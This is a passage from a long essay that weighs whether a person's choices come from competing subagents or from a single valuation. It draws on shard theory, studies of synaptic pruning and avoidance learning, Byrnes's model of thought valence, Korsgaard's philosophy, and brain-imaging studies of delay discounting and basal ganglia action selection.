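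The separate values in this example come entirely from the assumption that each reward changes only one layer. Describing the parts as agents adds nothing, since one could call any group of connections an agent. In ordinary training, a reward for any task usually changes all three layers, because each layer passes its output to the next. In 2024 Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues got different regions of a network to learn different things, but they had to block some of the updates deliberately. Pope accepts that real specialisation is much less strict than in his example and that real credit assignment is very noisy, which is why he replaced separate agents with a continuous distribution.

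This refinement makes the model of the brain more realistic but weakens the argument from pruning. The brain prunes connections between neurons, and one connection may belong to many configurations. If a connection serves a hundred of them equally often and the student gives up the one for Wednesday evenings, the connection loses 1% of its use. It will probably survive whether or not that configuration did anything to keep itself active.

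### Whether disuse removes circuits

Brains prune connections according to activity. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several weeks. Afterwards nearly all the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Closing both eyes did less damage than the sum of the effects of closing each, so connections from a closed eye weaken mainly when those from the other eye are active. Dorothy Schafer and colleagues showed in 2012 that immune cells in the brains of young mice engulf connections from the eyes, and more of them from the less active eye.

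These experiments concern sensory wiring in young animals. Closing an adult cat's eye does not have the same effect. In people, pruning in the frontal cortex continues into early adulthood, but it's unclear how much of it depends on use, and nobody has shown that it removes particular values.

Learning in later life often survives long disuse. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish that some of them had last studied fifty years before. They had forgotten much of it in the first few years, but the rest stayed nearly constant for about a quarter of a century, although most of them had hardly used it. Pavlov found that a dog's learned response can disappear when food stops following the signal and return after a rest, so the learning must have outlasted the behaviour. A liking for lollipops that is always outweighed may similarly stop affecting decisions without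 leaving the brain. In that case, circuits could be competing much more for influence than for survival.

### Whether a circuit can keep itself in use

A connection's own effect can help it survive, at least on a small scale. Each muscle fibre in a newborn mouse receives connections from several nerve cells, and all but one withdraw. In 2003 Mario Buffelli and colleagues weakened the signals from some of these nerve cells, and the connections with stronger signals tended to survive. The effect that matters here is on the muscle fibre, whereas Pope's argument requires a circuit to change what the whole animal does, and the animal's behaviour to bring the circuit back into use.

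A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose a circuit loses a tenth of its strength each week and gains 0.1 in any week when the student uses it. Over time, its average strength approaches the share of weeks in which she uses it. Her circuits for company and for chess both start at 0.5, and she enjoys both activities equally. Because she always agrees to the next evening out, she sees people in eight weeks out of ten and plays chess in only two. After ten weeks, the company circuit has risen to about 0.7 on average and the chess circuit has fallen to about 0.3. If the brain prunes circuits weaker than 0.3, it will on average prune the chess circuit the following week.

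The circuit for company lasts because of what her friends do when she says yes, though nothing in the model represents its own survival or plans for it. The model is good support for the modest claim that some habits create the conditions for their own use. The agency claim needs more evidence, such as a circuit that found another way to stay in use when her friends stopped writing.

Pope's conclusion about *most* retained circuits also depends on how common self-preserving circuits were before pruning and how much more likely they were to survive it. Peter Huttenlocher estimated in 1979 that connections in the human frontal cortex are about 50% denser in early childhood than in adults. For simplicity, suppose that each connection is a circuit and that pruning reduces 150 of them to 100. Even if every self-preserving circuit survived, at least 50 of the original 150, or one in three, would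 have to be self-preserving to make up half of the survivors. Several rounds of pruning could increase their share further. If they began as one in twenty and were twice as likely as the others to survive each round, they would be a majority after five rounds. This assumes that the brain makes no new circuits in the meantime, but a brain that is still learning makes them all the time.

Natural selection can produce elaborate ways of surviving because survivors reproduce, and small improvements accumulate over generations. Circuits do not have offspring, so although pruning can keep a circuit that happens to promote its own use, it can't refine that tendency into a strategy.

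### Whether credit assignment would correct it

A circuit that steers a person into using it will sometimes lead her away from something better. Reinforcement learning should then weaken the circuit, because each disappointing evening lowers the student's expectations of the next. Enough disappointing evenings would end the habit, however many invitations it had brought her.

But the correction works only if she finds out that something else is better. Suppose evenings out are worth 6 to her and a Wednesday choir would be worth 8, but she expects the choir to be worth only 5. If she always picks the option with the higher estimate, she will never try the choir. If she tries it once every ten weeks and corrects a tenth of the error each time, her estimate rises to 5.3, 5.57, 5.81 and then 6.03, so she switches after forty weeks. A circuit that made her try new things only once every fifty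 weeks would delay the switch to 200 weeks, nearly four years, without ever giving her a bad evening.

Experiments on avoidance show how long this can last. In the 1950s Richard Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier when a signal warned of an electric shock. After the experimenters turned the shocks off, many dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials, always leaving before they could discover that it was safe to stay. In later experiments with rats, the response faded sooner when experimenters kept the animals in place during the signal without shocking them.

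The dogs' habit of jumping protected itself in the sense that matters for Pope's argument, because it prevented the experience that would have removed it. But jumping presumably also relieved their fear, so ordinary learning may have been strengthening the habit too. Credit assignment probably removes habits whose harm a person soon notices, and leaves those whose harm is small, late or hidden. "Most circuits" seems too strong a description of the habits that remain, though they could include some very important ones.

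### Neurons that compete for work

The idea that parts of a brain look after themselves predates Pope. In *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982), Harry Klopf proposed that single neurons treat excitation as pleasure and inhibition as pain, and adjust their connections to get more excitation. In 2003, Sebastian Seung applied a related idea to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time. Seung's "hedonistic synapse" becomes more likely to release if reward follows a release, and less likely if reward follows a failure to release.

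In a simple version, a synapse that releases with probability p keeps a trace of 1 − p after a release and −p after a failure, and each reward changes its tendency to release in proportion to the trace. If p is 0.3, the trace is 0.7 after the 30% of trials with a release and −0.3 after the 70% without one. When rewards are unrelated to the synapse's releases, these changes cancel out on average. The synapse changes systematically only if its releases affect how much reward the brain gets.

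Seung's synapses all respond to the same reward signal, so adjusting each one separately tends to raise the reward of the whole brain. Although they are called selfish, they don't work against each other. Pope's circuits can conflict because how long each one lasts depends on how much it is used, whether or not that use brings reward.

Dennett came closer to Pope's view in a 2013 conversation, *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, where he developed his earlier picture of neurons that compete for energy and raw materials. He suggested that an idle neuron receives less of the chemicals it needs and may eventually die, which would explain why idle neurons take up new work so readily. One example he gave was an experiment in which Michael Merzenich joined two of a monkey's fingers together. The area of cortex devoted to the separate fingers shrank, freeing space for other functions.

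The monkey's neurons survived by taking on a different function. If neurons do compete to stay in use, their survival may not depend on which circuit uses them. The cells that now help the student arrange her Wednesday evenings could last just as long by helping her read.

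## The case for a single valuation

The student has one body, however many circuits her brain contains, so at nine o'clock on Wednesday she will be either at her desk or on her way to the bar. Some neuroscientists and philosophers take this as a reason to think that she also has a single valuation. They think that what feel like competing parts are considerations her brain weighs in that valuation, or thoughts it uses the valuation to grade one after another.

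### One body and one scale

Choosing ten thousand dollars over a hundred requires only a preference for more money. *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post about a scientific review of the same name, contrasts this with choosing between a film and a game of tennis, which differ in more than one way. The student's choice is difficult for the same reason, because an evening out and an evening of revision have no obvious unit in common.

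A *common currency* would be a single scale on which the brain values every kind of option. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover argued in 1996 that orderly choice is impossible without one. Economists had traditionally made a weaker claim. As Levy and Glimcher note in their 2012 review, *The root of all value*, economic theories treat people *as if* they valued everything on a common scale. The common-currency thesis is that the brain really does use such a scale, and Levy and Glimcher think imaging studies show where in the brain this happens.

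The thesis makes predictions about choices. If the student prefers an evening out over a film, and a film over an early night, she should prefer an evening out over an early night. Her exchange rates should also be consistent when multiplied together. If she would give up two films for an evening out and three coffees for a film, she should give up about six coffees for an evening out. And if she falls out with her friends, the evening out should become less attractive relative to every alternative, including those unrelated to her exam.

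Animals do some of this. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between three juices, two at a time and in varying amounts. They reported in 2008 that the exchange rate between the first juice and the third matched the rate between the first and second multiplied by the rate between the second and third. In 1998 Márta Balaskó and Michel Cabanac gave young iguanas ordinary food under a heat lamp and put lettuce, which they prefer, in a cold part of the enclosure. The colder it was near the lettuce, the less often the iguanas went to get it, so they were somehow trading taste against warmth.

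Having one body doesn't require a common scale. The student could make orderly choices without any sums by never going out two nights before an exam and otherwise accepting the first invitation she gets. But this rule ignores amounts, and the iguanas clearly took amounts into account.

A more serious problem is that theories of parts already include a common scale. In shard theory a bid of 4 beats a bid of 3, and the programs in Sotala's robot all vote on the same workspace. Bids and votes have to be comparable, or no part could win. Having one body may well require common units when a contest is decided, but several valuers could meet that requirement by bidding in the same units. The thesis excludes parts only if it adds that the brain first assigns each option a single value, using everything that matters to the person, and then chooses.

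In *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, Grabenhorst and Rolls propose that regions at the front of the brain first compute values on a common scale, and attractor networks then turn those values into a choice. An attractor network is a group of neurons that settles into one of several stable patterns, much as a ball on an uneven surface rolls into one of the dips. The options still compete, but only after the same system has valued them.

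The thesis may also cover only some decisions. Carruthers writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly regard *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of feelings and desires, as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature, and rejects the idea that it is an inner command for more or less of an experience. The common-currency claim is limited to intuitive decisions, so it leaves out those that people reason through in words. If the student's calculation about her remaining reading could move her without changing how either option feels, she would have a second route to action, which is roughly what Plato claimed for reason.

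### One thought at a time

Steven Byrnes, whose explanation of the salt-deprived rats Pope adopted, describes how a mind with one valuation could still be in conflict. He divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the drives. Byrnes compares them to two gears in one machine and warns against picturing them as competing agents. They make a decision in four steps.

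1. The cortex produces a thought, which might be a plan, a memory or an image of the bar.
2. Learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, estimate how the steering subsystem is about to react. One might predict tears and another goosebumps. One of them predicts valence, which for Byrnes means how good or bad the whole thought is.
3. The steering subsystem accepts the predicted valence or overrides it, using the other predictions and its own information about such things as pain and hunger.
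4. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, calls up ideas for making it happen, and can lead to action. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

Suppose the student thinks of her friends at the bar. The thought is good, so it stays, and she reaches for her phone. But the bar also reminds her of last term, when she went out two nights before an exam and then couldn't answer one of the questions. That thought is bad, so she drops the plan. Then she thinks of walking into Friday's exam well prepared, which is good, so she picks up her notes. The notes are dull, and soon she is thinking about the bar again. A single valuation has graded every thought, and its grade for the evening out has changed with what else she was thinking about.

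Byrnes accepts that possibilities also compete in parallel while the cortex is settling on a thought. He argues that whole thoughts have to occur one at a time because each is a pattern across much of the cortex, and two patterns that use the same neurons would interfere. A study of rats that Adam Johnson and David Redish published in 2007 offers some support. When the rats paused at a fork in a maze, their neural activity represented positions ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other.

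Such turn-taking would provide a mechanism for the Stoics' reply to Plato, because the student would never want to go out and reject going out at the same moment.

The evidence for the account as a whole is thinner. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. The finding supports the division between learner and teacher, but it is little evidence either way on whether there is one valuation. The essay also describes fruit flies, which have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the area where the flies learn associations. If each compartment controlled behaviour separately, a fly would be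 closer to a modular agent. According to the essay, nobody has confirmed the details of the theory, and testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

### Willpower and scheming without parts

In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes (2024) applies this account to someone who wants to get up but can't leave a soft pillow. He distinguishes thoughts about a thing from *self-reflective* thoughts, which also include the person thinking them. "Now solve for x" is a thought about algebra, while "here I am at my desk, solving for x" is self-reflective. The thought "myself getting up and catching the train" is appealing, and so is the feel of the pillow. While either is in mind, it prompts ideas for bringing it about or prolonging it. The first might lead to a plan to move one foot at a time, and the second to reasons why five more minutes would be fine. So the same mind can plan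 towards two contradictory goals by switching between them.

Plans for getting up have an advantage over plans for staying in bed, because the best of them use what the person knows about her own mind, which means thinking about herself. If she pictures herself lying in bed and missing the train, staying in bed stops being attractive. Byrnes explains *willpower* as the simplest of these plans, in which she keeps the thought of herself getting up at the centre of attention to keep out thoughts of the pillow. This often fails, and he suggests the reason is an innate dislike of controlling one's attention, which evolved because wandering thoughts are sometimes useful. The dislike resembles Fudenberg and Levine's cost of self-control, but Byrnes says he knows of no experiment that has looked for it.

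The same asymmetry limits how clever a plan driven by an urge can be. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man who is trying to quit smoking considers driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke will weaken his resolve. This plan requires him to think of himself breaking his commitment, which is unpleasant, so he drops it. He might still empty a bag to reach the cigarette at the bottom and then repack it, because he can do that without thinking about himself.

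This prediction is testable, and Bobonich's scheming ex-smokers are an apparent counterexample. Researchers could ask people who are quitting smoking to record their lapses as they happen. If many lapses followed long plans that the person disapproved of at every stage, that would count strongly against Byrnes's account. If nearly all of them were quick, or followed a change of mind, the agency claim would lose one of its best examples.

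### Why people feel that they contain parts

If the mind has a single valuation, we need to explain why so many people feel that there are several wanters inside them. Byrnes's *The Active Self* (2024), an earlier post in the same series, *Intuitive Self-Models*, starts from the fact that the brain is always learning to predict what happens next. A rock in the hand soon becomes predictable. The static on an untuned television stays unpredictable, but nobody needs to follow it. A live mouse keeps surprising us in ways that hold our attention, so the brain learns to treat unpredictability as a property of the mouse. Often we can't predict a creature's movements but can predict where they will lead. For example, when someone reaches for a cup, we may not know how her hand will move, but we know she will end up drinking coffee. The brain represents this pattern as *wanting*.

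A child learns to explain what people and animals do by what they want, then applies the same explanation to her own mind. When an idea appeals to her, plans she did not foresee come to mind, and what she imagined often happens. The natural explanation is that something in her mind wants it. Byrnes calls this imagined agent the *Active Self* and holds that nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

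People attribute a want to the Active Self when they are comfortable thinking of themselves as having it. The student can think "I am someone who studies" and go on planning to study, so studying seems to be what she wants. She is less comfortable thinking "I am someone who skips revision for the pub", so her desire to go to the pub seems to be an urge from outside. Byrnes thinks our noblest desires and our hunger both depend on groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, possibly a centimetre or two apart, so this sense of inside and outside does not mark a boundary between two systems.

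A brain can imagine more than one agent that wants things. Byrnes gives the example of someone who says her OCD is telling her to buy squirrel repellent. A client in Internal Family Systems therapy could arrive at a part like Sabby the snake in the same way, by fitting "X wants Y" to a pattern in her own thoughts. Sotala explains such characters similarly, but he thinks there is a separate process behind each one, whereas for Byrnes a recurring pattern of good and bad thoughts would be enough.

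Byrnes's best evidence is that the number of selves people feel they have varies much more than their motives do. Someone with dissociative identity disorder may feel they have several selves, and Byrnes compares switches between them to ordinary changes of mood. Some experienced meditators report no sense of agency at all, yet many of those in one study were still writing books or pursuing tenure.

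This is persuasive about feelings, but it undermines both sides. If feeling like several selves is no evidence of several valuations, feeling like one self is no evidence of a single one either. Byrnes also relies heavily on introspection, his own and other people's, and it has misled him at least once. He originally called the imagined wanter a "homunculus", but some readers protested that they experienced nothing of the kind. In 2026 he changed the term, saying he had underestimated how much people's self-concepts differ.

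### Combat and constitution

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher at Harvard, also starts from the fact that a person has only one body to act with, but she approaches the matter from ethics and asks what makes an action the person's own. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008, first published in 1999) contrasts two models of the soul. In the *combat model*, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that struggle for control. In the *constitution model*, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision.

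If the student leaves at nine because her wish for company was the stronger force, the combat model describes something that happened in her, like a hiccup, and it is hard to say what she herself contributed. Korsgaard compares a person to a city. When a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war unless its rulers ordered the attack in the proper way. Similarly, an action belongs to the student only if it comes from her as a whole, through whatever counts as her making up her mind.

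This seems to imply that when she leaves against her own judgement, nobody has acted, which she could use to excuse herself. Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees. A badly unified person still acts, but her actions are defective as actions.

The constitution model offers only limited support for a single valuation, since appetite still produces its own proposals. In *Practical Identity and Practical Principles*, DeMatteo (2019) interprets Korsgaard as holding that people construct a self because they need to unify their desires in order to act, and that someone studying the mind from outside might find no self there. DeMatteo considers this view basically incoherent. If it is coherent, it is compatible with a brain full of competing valuations, so it can't be evidence against them.

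Korsgaard's objection does count against any theory in which the strongest part simply wins. In Minsky's story, the child goes to bed because Sleep overpowers Play, and the child never decides to stop. But Byrnes's theory has no decider either, only thoughts that stay or go, so a single valuation would not by itself supply the person who decides, as Korsgaard requires.

### The same choices from one valuation or two parts

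Suppose the student has one part that bids for studying and another that bids for going out, and the higher bid wins. The first bids 6, or 4 if she is tired. The second bids 3, or 5 if she can see her friends' message. Now suppose she has a single valuation, in which studying is worth 3 − T − 2M more than going out, where T is 2 if she is tired and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if she can see the message and 0 otherwise. She studies whenever this difference is positive.

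| Situation | Bid for studying | Bid for going out | Advantage of studying in the single valuation | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, phone in the drawer | 6 | 3 | 3 | Studies |
| Rested, message in view | 6 | 5 | 1 | Studies |
| Tired, phone in the drawer | 4 | 3 | 1 | Studies |
| Tired, message in view | 4 | 5 | −1 | Goes out |

Nobody could tell from how she spends her evenings which of these is true. Her hesitation would not settle it, because either model could explain why people take longer to choose between options of nearly equal worth. Hiding the phone would not settle it either, because even with a single valuation she could foresee a tired evening while she is rested on Wednesday afternoon, and rank "phone with my flatmate" above "phone in the drawer".

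The trick works whatever rule the parts follow. Their choice depends on the situation, so one can write a function that, in each situation, gives the highest number to the option they would choose. If they choose partly at random, like the programs in Sotala's robot, the single valuer can pick each option with a probability proportional to its worth. The trick also works in reverse, since anyone can split one valuation into a part for each consideration.

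A single valuation that can depend on anything at all would fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. For the theory to make predictions, its proponents have to specify in advance which bodily states and framings affect the valuation, and by how much.

Experiments show that framing matters even when there is no sign of conflict. In 1998 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a set of crockery. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw only one of the sets offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, but people who saw both offered slightly more for the larger. Presumably people who saw one set judged how good it was as a set, while people who saw both noticed that the larger contained everything in the smaller. It would be odd to attribute the difference to a separate part of the mind that dislikes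 broken crockery.

*Compromising with Compulsion* explains how a single agent can contradict itself in a similar way. In its example, someone sorting pictures quickly checks each one only against the most common kind in its batch. He may label an ambiguous drawing as a rabbit in one batch and a duck in the next, and he has no reason to notice. The student might be doing much the same if at half past eight she judges an evening out as a reward after a long day, and the next morning judges it as a threat to her degree.

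None of this refutes the descriptive claim. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sotala says it is often more fruitful to think of a mind as many parts with conflicting beliefs and preferences. That could be true of the student even if her brain has one valuation, because "the company part is louder when she's seen the message" is easier to remember than 3 − T − 2M.

### Self-defeat and bargains with oneself

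People who believe in parts can reply that the student should be judged over many evenings. Suppose she has gone out before every exam for two years, regretted it every time, and known all along that she works well in the library. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes coherence as switching to a better strategy for your goals once you become aware of one. If she had a single valuation that learned from experience, she ought to have switched by now. If she has parts, her failure to switch is less surprising, because the library is a better strategy for only one of them.

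Sotala adds that many ways of combining several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the student has three parts that vote.

- The part for work ranks studying first, then sleep, then going out.
- The part for company ranks going out first, then studying, then sleep.
- The part for rest ranks sleep first, then going out, then studying.

Two of her three parts prefer studying to sleeping, two prefer sleeping to going out, and two prefer going out to studying. Whichever she does, a majority of the parts would prefer something else.

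A fixed scale could not produce a circle like this. But Byrnes expects circular preferences in people too, because his valuation grades thoughts, and the student may think of the same evening differently depending on what she compares it with. He also offers an explanation for why she doesn't learn from regret. On his account, the brain credits or blames whatever thought is active when something good or bad happens. She feels awful on Thursday morning with her notes open, so the blame may go to the notes, which would make the bar look even better next time.

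That explains why a habit doesn't improve, but it would less easily explain why one adapts. If she moved to the library and began finding reasons to leave early, then blocked her friends' messages and began running into them by accident, a believer in parts could fairly ask why an error in assigning blame, which involves no planning, kept leading her back to the same bar in new ways.

The other reply is that people bargain with themselves, which seems to require two parties. Byrnes's sleeper promises himself a mocha at the station if he gets there early enough to queue. On a parts view, one part has offered another a reward. Byrnes thinks the sleeper has only added something pleasant to the thought of getting up, which raises its valence enough for him to keep the plan. Ainslie would agree that the bargain doesn't require rival centres in the brain.

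The two views could make different predictions about what happens when someone breaks such a deal. Suppose the student promises herself a Saturday with her friends if she studies on Wednesday, does so, and then works through Saturday as well. Both views predict that the same offer will be less effective next week. But if only the part that wants company has been cheated, the part that wants food should have no reason to hold back, and the promise of a good breakfast should still get her to the library early. If she instead has a single valuation and has learned not to believe her own promises, the breakfast should motivate her less too. The two predictions might not differ, however, because someone with a single valuation could still learn about promises of company and promises of food separately.

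## Whether the brain computes one valuation or several

Since the student's behaviour cannot show how many valuations she has, researchers have used brain scanners to look for the valuations themselves. In the best-known attempt, they tested whether people have one brain system for immediate rewards and another for both immediate and later ones.

### Money today and money later

In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one paid at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40. Sometimes people could have the smaller sum the same day, and sometimes both sums were weeks away. At the end, the researchers paid each person for one of their choices, picked at random.

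McClure and his colleagues started from a formula that economists often use in place of Ainslie's hyperbolic one. A reward of size u is worth u now and βδᵗu after a delay of t. δ discounts the reward exponentially over time, while β reduces the value of any delayed reward by a further fixed proportion. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.99, then $20 is worth $20 today, $13.86 tomorrow and $13.72 the day after. They suspected that the two numbers reflect two brain systems, an impatient one that responds mainly to immediate rewards and a patient one that can also weigh distant rewards.

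The scans seemed to show both. Three regions rich in dopamine connections (the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex) were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Areas at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe were equally active whatever the delay. When people turned down same-day money, the frontal and parietal areas were more active than the dopamine-rich regions. When they took it, the two sets of regions were about equally active. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people choosing between drinks that came at once or after several minutes.

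### One signal at every delay

In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie, 2007) describes their experiment, in which ten people chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to six months later. Each person made at least 576 choices, enough for the researchers to work out each person's discount curve. The most impulsive person discounted more than ten times as steeply as the most patient.

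The researchers then looked for brain activity that followed each person's curve and found it in the same three regions that McClure had identified as impatient. Neither a steeper nor a shallower curve matched the activity better. The regions seemed to track what a reward was worth to that person at any delay.

A region like that would also produce McClure's result. Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per day.

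| Choice | Worth of the $20 | Worth of the $25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 today or $25 in two weeks | 20.0 | 14.7 | 34.7 |
| $20 in two weeks or $25 in four weeks | 11.8 | 10.4 | 22.2 |

A region that tracks how much is on offer would be about a third less active for the second choice, even though it discounts delayed rewards no more steeply than the person does.

McClure's team had anticipated this objection. They removed the effect of value statistically, and the difference between immediate and delayed choices remained. But they assumed that everyone discounted by a constant 7.5% a week. At that rate, moving both payments back two weeks lowers the value of the better option by about 14%, compared with 41% in the table. So their correction may have been too small.

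Glimcher and his colleagues proposed a stricter test. If a person's choices are a compromise between an impatient system and a patient one, the impatient system must discount delayed rewards more steeply than the person does. The researchers should therefore have found a brain area whose activity discounts more steeply than the person's choices, or failing that, two areas with different discount rates. They found neither. This is good evidence against large, separate systems but weaker evidence against small ones, because each point in a brain scan averages over an enormous number of neurons. Two intermingled populations of neurons, one impatient and one patient, could look like a single population with an intermediate discount rate.

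In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers added 60 days to every option in some of the choices. People discounted just as hyperbolically from day 60 as they had from the present. They seemed to want money as soon as possible, even when the soonest they could have it was in two months. The β formula doesn't predict this, since none of those rewards was immediate. The result is also awkward for Ainslie, because if people measure delay from the soonest reward on offer, a preference should not reverse just because both rewards have come closer. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, concluded that a few valuation areas act as a "final common pathway" to choice.

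### Later studies of delay

The pooled evidence mostly favours Kable and Glimcher, though Kable helped to pool it. *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) combined 80 scanning studies with 3,235 participants. Activity in the valuation areas reliably tracked the worth of a delayed reward, but comparing impulsive choices with patient ones did not reliably produce the expected differences. The frontal and parietal areas responded to the task itself and to difficult choices, which suggests that they help with hard decisions rather than promote patience. But only nine experiments made McClure's own comparison, between choices with and without an immediate reward, so the meta-analysis tests his result less thoroughly.

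*Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* found that part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the later, larger reward. A region that favours immediate rewards should show the opposite pattern. The result makes sense if the region tracks value, since a delayed reward has to be worth a lot to be chosen.

Other results fit a single valuation less well. In *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*, Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009) paired immediate and delayed rewards that people had found equally attractive when choosing. When people weren't choosing, the immediate rewards still had a stronger effect on behaviour and the brain. *Delay discounting without decision-making* also links activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala to immediacy when people don't have to choose.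 Ainslie would explain this by saying that precedents matter only when a person is deciding. But immediate rewards may also be more exciting, and excitement could add to the brain's response without changing how much the person values the reward.

People may also sometimes choose without giving each option a single overall value. Someone could compare the two amounts, then the two delays, and decide by whichever difference seems larger. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* points out that earlier studies had not checked whether other models explained reward-system activity better than discounting does. It concludes, as its title states, that this activity depends on how the individual compares options.

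Stimulating the brain is a more direct test than observing it. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left side of the frontal lobe. People then chose immediate money more often, but their ratings of the rewards' attractiveness did not change. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* attributes the effect of stimulating a different area to how well people keep their minds on future events. Both results suggest that something besides valuation affects which option people choose. Neither shows a second valuation, because an area can help keep a plan in mind without ranking the options.

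Recordings from single neurons also suggest that signals related to choice are widespread. Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, recorded 193 neurons in nine epilepsy patients who were choosing between $10 later and less money now. Activity just before the decision predicted the choice in 48 of the 50 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, and in about seven in ten of those in the amygdala and hippocampus. But this doesn't show that any region disagreed with the rest, because activity in that region would have to keep favouring the option that was not chosen.

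Erin Rich and Joni Wallis reported in 2016 that, as monkeys deliberated between two options, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex switched back and forth between the options' values. This alternation is what Byrnes would expect, and it is close to what the Stoics claimed. It does not show two contrary rankings held at the same time, which would support the mechanism claim.

### How the brain releases one action

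Besides valuing the options, the brain has to select one to act on. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain, select which of many competing systems controls the muscles. One of their arguments was that a central selector needs less wiring. If 20 systems each had to inhibit all the others, they would need 20 × 19 = 380 connections. With a central selector they need only 40, one in and one out for each system.

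The basal ganglia select an action by unblocking it. Their output cells are active by default, and this activity blocks every action. Each system sends a bid for an action to the *striatum*, the main input area of the basal ganglia. A strong bid quiets the output cells for that action, which releases it. Another pathway uses the total of all the bids to strengthen the block on every action.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why usually only one action is released. Suppose the block on each action is 2, plus 0.3 times the sum of all the bids, minus that action's own bid. With bids of 8, 5 and 2, the blocks are −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, so only the first action is released, because only its block is below zero. If the first system stops bidding, the block on the second action falls to −0.9 and that action is released, although its own bid has not changed.

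Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours over 500 million years ago, have basal ganglia with much the same layout as ours. Stephan Guyenet's *The Hungry Brain* (2017) describes how different regions of a lamprey's brain bid for tracking prey, clinging to a rock or fleeing. If a predator appears, the bid for fleeing rises and the other actions stay blocked. This resembles the bidding in shard theory. Vertebrates seem to have an equivalent of Selfridge's decision demon for movement, though Minsky doubted that every mind needs one.

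Whether this supports the mechanism claim depends on whether a bid is already a valuation. In the loosest sense it is, since bids determine which option wins. But a valuation of an option should depend on what the option leads to, and some bids don't depend on that. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar repulsive by pairing it with illness. When the rats were given the lever again, they pressed it less, so the bid had followed the worth of the sugar. Adams then found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, because their bid had become a habit that no longer followed the sugar's worth.

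Henry Yin and colleagues later found that the two kinds of control depend on different parts of the striatum. Damage to the outer part made even heavily trained rats sensitive to the food's value again, and damage to the inner part made rats press however little they valued the food. So a brain can contain two systems that produce different actions and can each work without the other, which is most of what the mechanism claim requires. But the same sugar trained both systems, so they resemble two estimates of one quantity, one out of date, more than two parts with different goals.

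The hypothalamus is a better place to look for different wants. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of separate circuits, each for one goal such as feeding, drinking or mating, and calls the striatum a "parliament" that arbitrates between goals. Some of these circuits can drive behaviour almost by themselves. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to switch on a group of hunger neurons in well-fed mice, and the mice began eating within minutes. But a mouse with a single valuation would also start eating if hunger neurons increased the weight of food in that valuation. The experiment shows that the drives are separate, but not where the brain combines them.

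### Dopamine neurons that disagree

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error in Sutton and Barto's model. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. If all of them send the same signal to the whole brain, everything the brain learns about value comes from one score, which would fit well with the brain computing a single valuation.

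Dopamine neurons turn out to be more varied. Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from mice running through a virtual maze and reported in 2019 that many of these neurons also responded to things such as the mouse's position and speed. In 2024 Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed that each neuron signals the error for only some features of the situation. Suppose the student expects an evening out to be worth 5, of which 3 comes from the company and 2 from the music. One group of neurons would correct the first figure and another group the second, but both corrections would depend on the same overall reward, so the brain would still have a single standard of success.

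Beren Millidge and colleagues went further in 2024 and gave each kind of reward its own error signal. In their model, an animal learns how much food and how much water to expect from each place, and its needs set the weights when it adds the two together:

worth = (hunger × expected food) + (thirst × expected water).

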